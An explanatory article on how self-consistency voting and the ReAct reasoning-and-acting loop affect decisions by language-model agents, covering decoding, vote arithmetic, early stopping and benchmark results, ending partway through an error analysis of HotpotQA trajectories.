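# Self-consistency and ReAct in language-model agents: what the reasoning method changes about decisions

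## How a language-model agent reaches a decision

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to choose actions, such as which page to open, which command to run or which hotel to book. The model only produces text. The rest of the program reads that text, carries out the action it names and returns the result to the model, which then produces more text.

Two methods from 2022 shaped how people build language-model agents. Self-consistency has a model work through the same question several times and takes the most common answer. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, has a model alternate between writing out its reasoning and taking actions, with the result of each action added to its prompt. Both methods grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, a slightly earlier technique. Researchers still disagree about why the two methods improve results.

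### From a context to a word

A language model reads a text, called its context, and gives every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an agent, the context consists of instructions, examples, earlier steps and tool results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which the token "Paris" has a probability of 0.92. The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

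Decoding is the business of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "Paris" would come up about 92 times in 100. A setting called temperature, T, reshapes the probabilities before the draw:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at a temperature of 2, about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a temperature near zero amounts to greedy decoding, a temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and a very high temperature makes all tokens equally likely. Temperature affects only how often the model draws a token other than the most probable one. As *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial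 Intelligence* (2026) points out, it does not change what the model has learned.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) picks the most likely token at each step, so it can miss a better answer that depends on an unlikely early word. It also doesn't make agents repeatable in practice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts by agents, with ten runs of each set-up, and scores varied from run to run even at temperature 0. For one agent that used the model Qwen3-32B, the variation was larger at temperature 0 (1.2%) than at 0.6 (0.7%). If a method's advantage in a single run is only about three percentage points, it may therefore be luck.

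### Writing the steps down

An exemplar is a sample question and answer in the prompt for the model to imitate. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added reasoning steps to the exemplars' answers. In one exemplar, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then got a new question about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After the ordinary exemplar, it answered 27. After the chain-of-thought exemplar, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

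With eight such exemplars, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models more than doubled their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and did worse than with exemplars that had no reasoning. On problems that take a single step, the technique helped very little or made results worse.

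Each token a model writes becomes part of the context for the next, so a chain of thought gives the model both more computation and intermediate results it can use. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. In one test, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. It was also about the same when the model gave its answer before its reasoning. Having the model write only the equation helped little on GSM8K, but it did help on problems that took one or two steps.

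So both the content of the steps and their place before the answer seem to matter. The dots are weaker evidence than they may seem, because nobody had trained those models to use dots, and a string of dots as long as an equation adds only a little computation.

The researchers also read a sample of the reasoning chains from one model, LaMDA. Of 50 that ended in a correct answer, 48 were sound throughout. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 23 were nearly right, with an arithmetic error or a missing step, and 27 had misunderstood the question or lost coherence. Running a problem again may well correct a small error, but is less likely to correct a misunderstanding.

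### Models that reason without being asked

Since 2024 developers have trained models to reason before they answer. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, which OpenAI trained through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write a long chain of thought first. On the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. o1's accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI gave it more time to think.

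The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question its researchers sampled 16 attempts from the model. A program checked the final answer of each attempt, and its format, and assigned a reward. The score that drove the training compared each attempt with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

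Training made attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The reward did not measure the quality of the reasoning, but during training the responses grew longer and the model began to check its work and try alternatives. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

A reasoning model is one that writes long reasoning before its answer by default. Current ones have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they write. OpenAI's developer guide lists levels from "none" to "max", but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none". The reasoning may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and it takes up room in the context even when the user cannot see it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, thinking is always on in these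 models, and the effort setting controls its depth. The guide also tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests.

The 2022 results are harder to apply to these newer models, which write a chain of thought even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Wei and colleagues could compare one model with and without a chain of thought. On the newer models, an experimenter can reduce the reasoning effort but can't turn reasoning off, and asking for a chain of thought changes little. The experimenter can still ask the same question ten times and count how often each answer appears.

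### The agent as a policy

An agent has to choose more than once. Researchers describe its way of choosing as a policy, π(a|c), which gives the probability of each action a in a context c. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write the context at step t as

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

where each o is an observation, meaning whatever the environment or a tool returns, and each a is an action. The context grows at every step. An agent that opens a hotel's page at step 3 chooses at step 4 with that page in front of it. ReAct also counts written thoughts as actions, and a thought changes the context but leaves the outside world as it was. The full sequence of thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt is a trajectory.

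The formula simplifies how real agents work. A model keeps nothing between calls, as *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) explains, so the program must send the history back each time, and somebody has to decide how much of it to send. The context may also hold a list of available tools, notes from a longer-term memory, the current goal and a record of progress towards it. Peleg Pelc and colleagues traced two popular open-source agents, OpenCode and OpenClaw, and found that both replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

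Whether an agent's past reasoning stays in its context can change its results. When Peleg Pelc and colleagues deleted a simple ReAct agent's past reasoning from its history but left the actions and their results, the agent did worse on reasoning tasks and slightly better on coding tasks. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 dropped reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it where it is available. Two agents both called ReAct may therefore make decisions from rather different context.

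### Three ways to change a decision

Take the model as fixed, with no further training. There are then three ways to get a different decision out of it.

- **Compute more on the same context.** The model writes reasoning r before it acts, and chooses from π(a|c, r). Everything in r comes from the model and from c.
- **Draw more samples from the same distribution.** The program runs the model k times on the same c and keeps one of the results, for instance the most common.
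- **Put something new into the context.** A tool or a person supplies an observation o, and the model chooses from π(a|c, o).

Suppose a traveller wants three nights in Lisbon, with breakfast, for no more than €450. The context lists two hotels: the Alba, at €130 a night plus €18 a night for breakfast, and the Brisa, at €140 a night with breakfast included. A model that answers at once may pick the Alba because its listed price is lower. If the model writes out the sums first, it calculates that the Alba costs 3 × 148 = €444 and the Brisa 3 × 140 = €420, and it picks the Brisa. It does this using only facts that were already in the context.

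Suppose the program now asks the model ten times. In eight runs the model does the sum correctly and picks the Brisa, and in two it leaves breakfast out of the sum and picks the Alba. A vote returns the Brisa, so the two errors don't affect the result. The Brisa is the model's modal answer, the one it gives most often for this context. But if the model left out breakfast in eight of the ten runs, the modal answer would be the Alba, and the vote would return the mistake more reliably than a single run does.

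Then the agent opens the Brisa's booking page and finds that the hotel is full on the second night. The right choice is now the Alba, at €444. The list said nothing about vacancies, so no amount of arithmetic would have turned this up, and a hundred samples could have agreed on a hotel with no room. Reasoning may still have played a part, if the model wrote that it should check for a room before booking. The page supplied the fact, all the same. (An out-of-date page could just as easily have pushed the agent from a good choice to a bad one.)

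Self-consistency combines written reasoning with repeated samples. ReAct combines written reasoning with new observations, and an act-only agent runs the same loop without the written reasoning. ReAct differs from a model that answers immediately in both reasoning and observations, so if ReAct scores higher, the improvement could come from either or both.

Taking the most common of several sampled answers can raise a model's score much more on one benchmark than on another. When OpenAI did this with 64 answers from o1, the model's AIME score rose from 74.4% to 83.3%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score rose only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and on the biology questions in that set it fell slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%.

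### The question in dispute

Views differ on how much ReAct and self-consistency themselves contribute when an agent using them makes better decisions. One view is that the methods improve decisions, based mainly on the gains that Yao and colleagues reported for ReAct and that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) reported for voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Another is that the prompt's contents matter more, so a plain agent with the right facts and examples will match or beat an elaborate one without them. Others hold that there is no general ranking, because the answer depends on the task and the model.

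Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or goals that a program can check. In GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, the model normally answers a question without looking anything up, so these benchmarks mainly test the effect of extra computation and extra samples. HotpotQA and FEVER require facts that a model may or may not remember, and in the remaining four benchmarks an agent usually has to act to get the information it needs.

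- **GSM8K:** school maths word problems of several steps. By 2024 the best models did so well on it that OpenAI no longer found it useful for telling them apart.
- **MATH-500:** 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics.
- **GPQA-Diamond:** difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, at the level of a specialist with a doctorate.
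- **HotpotQA:** questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages.
- **FEVER:** claims to label as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from Wikipedia.
- **ALFWorld:** a text game in which the agent does household chores, such as finding a pepper shaker and putting it in a drawer.
- **WebShop:** a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a written request.
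- **WebArena:** working replicas of several kinds of website, among them a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, with errands to complete on them.
- **GAIA:** questions for a general assistant, with short answers that often take web searches, file reading and other tools to reach.

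## The case for sampling and voting: self-consistency

A hard problem can usually be solved in several ways. Wang and colleagues based self-consistency on the hypothesis that sound reasoning leads to the same answer each time, while mistakes can lead to many different ones. A model that works through the problem many times should therefore reach the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. The method needs no further training, no second model to check the work and no human labels.

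### The algorithm

The starting point is a context c, made up of chain-of-thought exemplars and a question.

1. Run the model on c at a temperature above zero and let it finish. The response contains reasoning r and an answer a.
2. Do this m times from the same c. No response appears in the context of another.
3. Parse the responses. The exemplars all end with "The answer is", so the model's responses usually do too, and for arithmetic the program takes the first number after those words.
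4. Return the answer that the most responses gave:

â = argmax_a Σ_{i=1}^{m} 1[a_i = a]

The term 1[a_i = a] is 1 if response i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. The winner only needs more votes than any other answer, as Park, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Funnel of Thoughts*, even though people call this majority voting.

In one test problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far did he ride between them? With greedy decoding, Google's model PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and then calculated 45 − 20 = 25. Although their reasoning differs, these two chains count as two votes for 25.

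### Adding up the chains

Wang and colleagues describe the vote as marginalising over reasoning paths, which means adding up the probabilities of all the chains that lead to the same answer:

P(a|c) = Σ_r P(r, a|c)

Nobody can list every possible chain, but the share of samples that end in a is an estimate of this sum. Suppose one chain leads to 40 and has a probability of 0.12, while five chains lead to 25 and have a probability of 0.08 each. The most probable single chain gives 40, yet the model's total probability of answering 25 is 0.40. (Real chains are much longer and each is extremely improbable, but the sums work the same way.)

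Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the raw probability of its response, so that chains the model finds more probable count for more. With PaLM-540B on GSM8K, this gave an accuracy of 59.9%, not much above the 56.5% of greedy decoding. A raw probability shrinks with every token, so this weighting favours short responses. It also counts probability twice, because probable chains already turn up more often in the sample.

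The researchers then corrected for length, using the weight

w_i = exp((1/K) Σ_{k=1}^{K} log P(t_k | c, t_1, …, t_{k−1}))

where t_1 to t_K are the tokens of response i. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Accuracy rose to 74.1%, but a plain vote scored 74.4%. The corrected weights were nearly equal for all the responses, so the weighted vote was close to a plain count. The model's probabilities evidently did little to separate good solutions from bad ones.

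### The results of 2022

Wang and colleagues tested UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion), two versions of GPT-3 (175 billion) and PaLM (540 billion). They used the exemplars from Wei and colleagues, sampled 40 responses to each question and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared the vote with a single greedy chain of thought.

Sampling and voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. The model had less room to improve on tasks it already did well, rising from 91.9% to 93.7% on the simple sums of AddSub and from 95.3% to 96.4% on the easier part of a school science exam. Weak models gained little in absolute terms. UL2 rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, and it scored zero with and without the vote on a task of joining the last letters of four words.

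Voting also raised accuracy on some tasks where a single chain of thought had lowered it. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-540B scored 85.8% without reasoning, 81.0% with one greedy chain, and 88.4% with a vote over 40 chains.

To test whether any 40 attempts would help as much, Wang and colleagues also ran LaMDA on GSM8K with the exemplars in 40 different orders, decoded each greedily and took a vote. Accuracy rose only from 17.1% to 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for 40 sampled chains. Choosing the most probable of several sampled responses also helped less than voting. This is fairly good evidence for their view that the variety of the reasoning matters, as well as the number of attempts.

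Most of the gain came from the first five or ten samples. The share of samples that agreed with the winning answer was also closely correlated with accuracy, so a split vote could serve as a warning that the model's answer was uncertain.

These models are now old, and voting has less room to improve the scores of the best current ones on the same tests. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) points out that a model that solves 98% of MATH-500 in one pass needs only one sample for most of its problems. Voting can still help on harder problems. Park and colleagues took 32 samples per problem from each of six open-weight reasoning models. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the average single run scored 60.7% and the vote scored 75.0%. On two easier sets, the average single run scored 93.8% and the vote 96.5%.

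### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is correct with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others. A vote of five is correct if at least three samples are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

So five votes raise accuracy from 60% to 68.3%. If each sample is correct only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 31.7%, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model is more likely to produce.

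With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win without being right half the time. Say the model gives the correct answer in 40% of samples. If its errors scatter over four wrong answers at 15% each, the correct answer is the modal answer, and it will usually win. If a single wrong answer draws 45% and the remaining 15% scatters widely, the wrong answer will win in the long run. The table shows how often a vote returns the correct answer, with ties broken at random. (The figures for 40 and 1,000 samples are approximate.)

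| Probabilities for one question | 1 sample | 5 samples | 40 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, correct 60% | 60% | 68% | 90% | 100% |
| Two answers, correct 40% | 40% | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| Correct 40%, four errors at 15% each | 40% | 55% | 95% | 100% |
| Correct 40%, one error 45%, the rest scattered | 40% | 45% | 37% | 4% |

In the last row, accuracy rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. Five votes are enough to screen out the rare errors but too few to distinguish 45% from 40% reliably. An experimenter who stopped at five samples would conclude that voting helped on this question, but one who took 1,000 would conclude that it hurt.

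The pattern follows from how a lead grows. If the two leading answers have probabilities p_1 and p_2, then after n samples the lead of the first over the second averages n(p_1 − p_2), with a standard deviation of

√(n[p_1 + p_2 − (p_1 − p_2)²])

The more probable answer's average lead grows in proportion to the number of samples, n, while the random variation in that lead grows only in proportion to √n, so the more probable answer eventually wins the vote. If the gap between the two answers' probabilities is half as large, voting needs roughly four times as many samples to be equally reliable. The formula is the same whether or not the more probable answer is correct.

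The samples are independent, as this arithmetic requires, because each is a fresh draw from the same context. When people call a model's errors correlated, they usually mean that it tends to give the same wrong answer every time. That wrong answer has a high probability, so drawing more samples reinforces it instead of correcting it. Whether current models' errors are spread across many answers or concentrated on a few is an empirical question, covered in the section on when voting corrects errors.

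Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *PETS*, use this limit to define the self-consistency rate, which is the probability that a vote of B samples returns the modal answer. Their method divides a fixed number of samples among many questions to maximise that rate. On GPQA they reached a perfect rate with up to 75% fewer samples than an equal division would need. A perfect rate means that the smaller vote always matched the larger one, but both can be wrong. Park and colleagues give an example from a maths competition where the most common answer among 32 samples was 2 and the correct answer was 9.

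By the same arithmetic, two models with the same benchmark score can gain different amounts from voting. Suppose each gets 60% of a test right in a single run. The first has a 60% chance of getting each question right, so its score would approach 100% with enough votes. The second always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, so voting changes nothing.

### Stopping early

Drawing forty samples is wasteful if the first ten already make the winning answer clear. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) generate one sample at a time and stop once the most common answer seems unlikely to change. If ten samples split 8, 1 and 1 among three answers, more samples probably won't change the result, but they could if the split is 4, 4 and 2.

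Their rule considers only the two leading answers, with v_1 and v_2 votes. Let θ be the first answer's true share of the votes that go to either. If every value of θ is equally likely beforehand, then after the votes θ follows a Beta(v_1 + 1, v_2 + 1) distribution, and the probability that the leader is really ahead is

P(θ > 0.5) = ∫_{0.5}^{1} θ^{v_1} (1 − θ)^{v_2} dθ / ∫_{0}^{1} θ^{v_1} (1 − θ)^{v_2} dθ

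The probability that the leading answer is the model's most common one is 98.9% at 8 votes to 1 and 50% at 4 to 4. Aggarwal and colleagues stop sampling at 95%, so four identical answers at the start are enough (96.9%). Across 17 sets of tasks and three models, this rule needed on average 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed vote and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. The rule tests only whether the leading answer is the most common one, so sampling will also stop very soon when a model nearly always makes the same mistake.

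*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between written reasoning and short programs that compute the answer. Sampling can stop when the two kinds of solution agree, and the Beta rule runs alongside this check in case solutions of one kind converge on an answer on their own.

Cutting individual chains short also saves computation. Park and colleagues pause all 32 chains at fixed points and record the vote of any chain that has already given an answer. Among the rest, they drop those with the most hesitation words, such as "Wait" and "perhaps", which appeared more often in chains that went wrong. The result and the full vote were both right or both wrong in 3,580 of 3,600 cases, and the method took 28.8% less computation.

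It's riskier to interrupt a single chain, ask repeatedly for its current answer and stop when the replies agree. Those replies all depend on the same unfinished reasoning, so their agreement shows only that the answer hasn't changed yet. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 such rules in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, and none met the standards the researchers had set in advance. One rule saved 32% of the tokens, but one in nine of its stops gave an answer that the chain later changed.

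### Weighting votes by confidence

Wang and colleagues got nothing from weighting votes by probability, but a model may be a better judge of its work when it looks back at it. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, add a short prompt after each response and ask the model to rate the answer as 0 or 1. The probability that the model gives to the token "1" becomes the confidence score c_i. The weights and the vote are then

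w_i = exp(c_i/T) / Σ_j exp(c_j/T)

â = argmax_a Σ_i w_i · 1[a_i = a]

The temperature T here controls how far confidence can override the count, and is unrelated to the sampling temperature. Suppose three samples give the answer 40 with a confidence of 0.5 each, and two give 25 with a confidence of 0.9 each. At T = 1, 40 wins with 50.1% of the weight. At T = 0.2, 25 wins with 83%. A very high T gives a plain vote, and a T near zero selects the most confident response.

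Weighting the votes could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. With two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time, an unweighted vote needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If correct answers carried twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than ten would be enough.

But the confidence scores have to differ between right and wrong answers to the same question. Imagine that a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and attaches a confidence of 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. Those scores are perfectly calibrated, yet they leave every vote exactly as it was. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the best-calibrated of their four kinds of score was in fact the least useful for voting. (In their own tests, ten samples weighted by the best kind did as well as about 19 plain votes.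 Later sections weigh this against other evidence.)

Confidence can also help determine when to stop sampling. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes ReASC, a method that stops if confidence in a response is high enough. Otherwise, it continues sampling and gives high-confidence responses more weight in the Beta rule.

### When answers are free text

Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple-choice letters. Two good summaries of a report will almost never be identical, so each candidate would get one vote. We can run computer programs on the same inputs and group them by their outputs, but ordinary prose has no such test.

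Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the candidate answers into one prompt and ask the model to choose the most consistent. In one case the candidates were lists of names, no two of which matched. The model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others, which is a sensible extension of voting.

With eight candidates from Google's PaLM 2-L, this method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for a counted vote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful answers 67.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for greedy decoding. With 16 candidates, accuracy on GSM8K fell. The researchers suspect that the model had more trouble using the longer prompt and miscounted the answers. A counted vote avoids these problems, so there is little reason to replace it when answers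 can be compared exactly.

The choice also depends on the instruction. For summaries, asking for the most detailed candidate gave better results than asking for the most consistent one, but the model is then judging quality rather than measuring agreement. In Moghe and Chin (2026), *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, there is no vote, because a later model reads several agents' findings about a visual puzzle and writes a program that may draw on all of them.

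### Voting on an agent's actions

An agent makes many decisions before reaching a final answer, so its designer must choose what to vote on. One option is to vote at every step. The program samples k actions given the current context c_t, carries out the most common one and adds the result to the context. All k candidates share the same history, including any earlier mistake.

The clearest success comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks, and asked for one move. They sampled until one move was k votes ahead of every other.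 If the correct move has a probability p and faces a single rival, it wins with a probability of

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

This goes to 1 as k grows, if p is above 0.5. With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes at each step gives a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%. The model's actual error rate was well below 1%. The system used a lead of three, threw away overlong or badly formatted responses, and made every move correctly.

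Few tasks suit voting this well. Each position had one correct move under the strategy, the context contained everything relevant, and in a trial of 10,000 positions no step went wrong in both of two separate runs. Most agents have several reasonable actions to choose from, and can write the same action in several ways. For example, "ls -ltr" and "ls -trl" list files in the same way, but an exact count treats them as different votes. In *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) took five samples per request and found no single majority command in 86% of cases. They instead scored each action by the probabilities of its tokens. On 50 WebShop shopping requests, greedy decoding succeeded 16.0% of the time, voting over ten samples 18.0%, and scoring by token probabilities 24.6%.

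Another remedy is to group equivalent actions before counting votes. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had a model group the actions proposed by an agent that browses websites. On a smaller version of WebArena, success rose from 38.8% with one candidate per step to 43.2% with ten. On Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks take more steps, it fell from 22.6% to 15.1% with twenty. Lee and colleagues think votes still split between similar actions. When a model read five candidates along with the current page and chose one, success on the longer tasks reached 27.4%, compared with 20.2% for a vote of five. That figure comes from a single run, but the gap is wide.

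Voting on actions may also fail to improve on greedy decoding. In *Don't Overthink It*, Sethi (2026) tested a small model on 30 household tasks in which it copied its next action from a list. It succeeded in 36.7% of attempts with greedy decoding, with four votes per step, and with eight. Sethi attributes this to the model's limits. Another reason may be that a greedy choice from a short list is usually already close to the most common sampled choice, whereas a long chain of thought gives greedy decoding many chances to depart from the most common answer.

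An agent sometimes needs variety more than agreement. The software agent in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) samples 16 candidates at each step and compares the proposed tool calls, ignoring the reasoning before them. When at least two candidates would change a file, it favours a change that the others support. While it's still exploring, it favours an action unlike those it has already taken, since repeating a search rarely turns up anything new.

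### Voting on whole trajectories

The other option is to run the whole agent several times and vote on the results. This is closer to the original method, but the runs no longer share a context after the first step. Each run may open different pages, so the program gathers new observations as well as more samples.

A plain vote then throws much of that information away. Suppose that three copies of the agent look for the Lisbon traveller's hotel. Two work only from the list and choose the Brisa. The third opens the booking page, finds the Brisa full and chooses the Alba. The vote goes to the Brisa by two to one, and the only trajectory that held the decisive fact loses. (The copies must also stop short of booking, or the traveller may end up with three reservations.)

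Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small selector that scores each answer using both its vote count and the evidence behind it. The selector receives the searches and retrieved passages of every trajectory and links trajectories that found the same passage or document. With 16 trajectories per question, it averaged 78.6% on three sets of difficult search tasks that included GAIA, compared with 75.5% for a vote. On simpler questions, choosing among eight trajectories with the selector came within 0.4 percentage points of a vote over 64. The selector needs training on examples with known answers, which self-consistency was designed to avoid.

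## The case for alternating reasoning and action: ReAct

Neither a chain of thought nor a vote brings in new facts, so a model that has a film's release date wrong will reason from the wrong date. An agent that acts without writing any reasoning can look the date up, but it has to choose its next action directly from a long record of pages and results. Yao and colleagues had a single model alternate between reasoning and acting.

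"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" calls the two benefits of alternating reasoning and action "reason to act" and "act to reason". Written reasoning helps an agent choose its next action, because the agent can set out a plan, note what it has done and change course when something fails. Actions provide facts for the next step of reasoning. The paper compares this with cooking, where a cook with no salt may think of using soy sauce, and one who doesn't know how to make dough may look for a recipe.

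### Thoughts as actions

An ordinary agent chooses from a set A of actions that its environment accepts, such as searching or clicking. ReAct enlarges this set to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. When the agent acts on its environment, both the action and the result join the context:

c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

When it writes a thought, only the thought does:

c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)

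The model reads this thought before it chooses its next action. The notation in *LiteResearcher* (2026), which describes a way to train web-research agents, splits each step into two draws. With H_{t−1} for the history so far and τ_t for the thought, these are

τ_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1})

a_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1}, τ_t)

The model's overall probability of choosing an action a is then a sum over all the thoughts it might have written first:

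P(a | H) = Σ_τ π(τ | H) π(a | H, τ)

Self-consistency estimates a sum of the same form by sampling many chains. A ReAct agent samples one thought and acts on it, so an improbable thought can lead to an action the model would rarely take.

Learning to use such a large set of actions from scratch would be very hard. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues therefore used PaLM-540B, which could already write fluent English, without training it further. They included exemplars in its prompt, each a complete trajectory of a person solving a sample task and writing down their thoughts along the way. They used six exemplars for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, with a thought before each action, and adding more exemplars didn't help. Household chores and shopping can take dozens of actions, so for those tasks they included thoughts at only a few points in the exemplars and left the timing of new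 thoughts to the model.

### One question, step by step

For HotpotQA and FEVER, the agent had three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with a given title or, if no such page existed, five similar titles. "Lookup" returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, like the find function in a browser. "Finish" submitted an answer. Better search tools existed, but the researchers wanted the model to find information by reasoning.

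One of the exemplars asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) It goes like this:

1. The first thought sets out a plan: find the orogeny, then the area, then the area's elevation. The action is a search for "Colorado orogeny", which returns a general description.
2. The next thought notes that the description doesn't mention an eastern sector. A lookup of "eastern sector" returns a sentence naming the High Plains.
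3. A search for "High Plains" returns only a notice that the name refers to two different regions.
4. The agent decides that it needs the American one and searches for "High Plains (United States)". The page gives a range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. A last thought connects this figure to the question, and the agent finishes with it.

In steps 2 and 4, the model uses a thought to choose a better query after a disappointing result, which is reasoning to act. Retrieving the elevation in step 4 is acting to reason, because the model may not have known it.

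The researchers made their comparison prompts by cutting parts out of the same exemplars. Removing the thoughts leaves a list of actions and results, which makes the agent act-only. Removing the actions and results leaves a chain of thought that includes, from memory, the fact that the High Plains rise from 1,800 to 7,000 feet. Removing all three leaves only the question and answer. Because every method gets the same sample questions, a difference in score can't come from one prompt having better questions.

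### Searching Wikipedia

The table gives PaLM-540B's scores. On HotpotQA, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. The self-consistency vote used 21 chains of thought sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

| Method | Written reasoning | Search | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | no | no | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | yes | no | 29.4% | 56.3% |
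| Self-consistency (CoT-SC) | yes, 21 samples | no | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Act-only | no | yes | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | yes | yes | 27.4% | 60.9% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored lower than a plain chain of thought, although it could search Wikipedia and the chain of thought could not. It also scored slightly lower than answering directly. Search lowered the model's score by 3.0 percentage points without written reasoning and by 2.0 with it. On FEVER, search raised the score by 1.8 points without reasoning and by 4.6 with it. The researchers suggest that looking things up helps on FEVER because a true claim and a false one may differ in a single detail. One claim called *Reign Over Me* an American film made in 2010. The chain of thought accepted the date, while the ReAct agent read that the film came out in 2007 and rejected the claim.

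Written reasoning helped more when the model could search. On HotpotQA, it raised the score by 1.7 points with search and 0.7 without. On FEVER, it raised the score by 2.0 points with search and lowered it by 0.8 without. Yao and colleagues' account predicts this pattern, since reasoning should help an agent choose what to look up.

These differences are small, though. A score near 28% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. When the researchers ran ReAct on a random subset of 500 questions to compare PaLM with GPT-3, PaLM scored 29.4%, two points above its score in the main table. That is as large as the gap between ReAct and the chain of thought, so the safest reading is that this search tool gave the model no clear advantage on HotpotQA. (GPT-3 scored 30.8% on the same subset.)

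### How the errors changed

Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each method, to see why search didn't help more.

| Cause of a wrong answer | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning (hallucination) | 56% | 0% |
| Reasoning error | 16% | 47% |
| Empty or uninformative search | – | 23% |
| Right answer in the wrong words | 28% | 29% |

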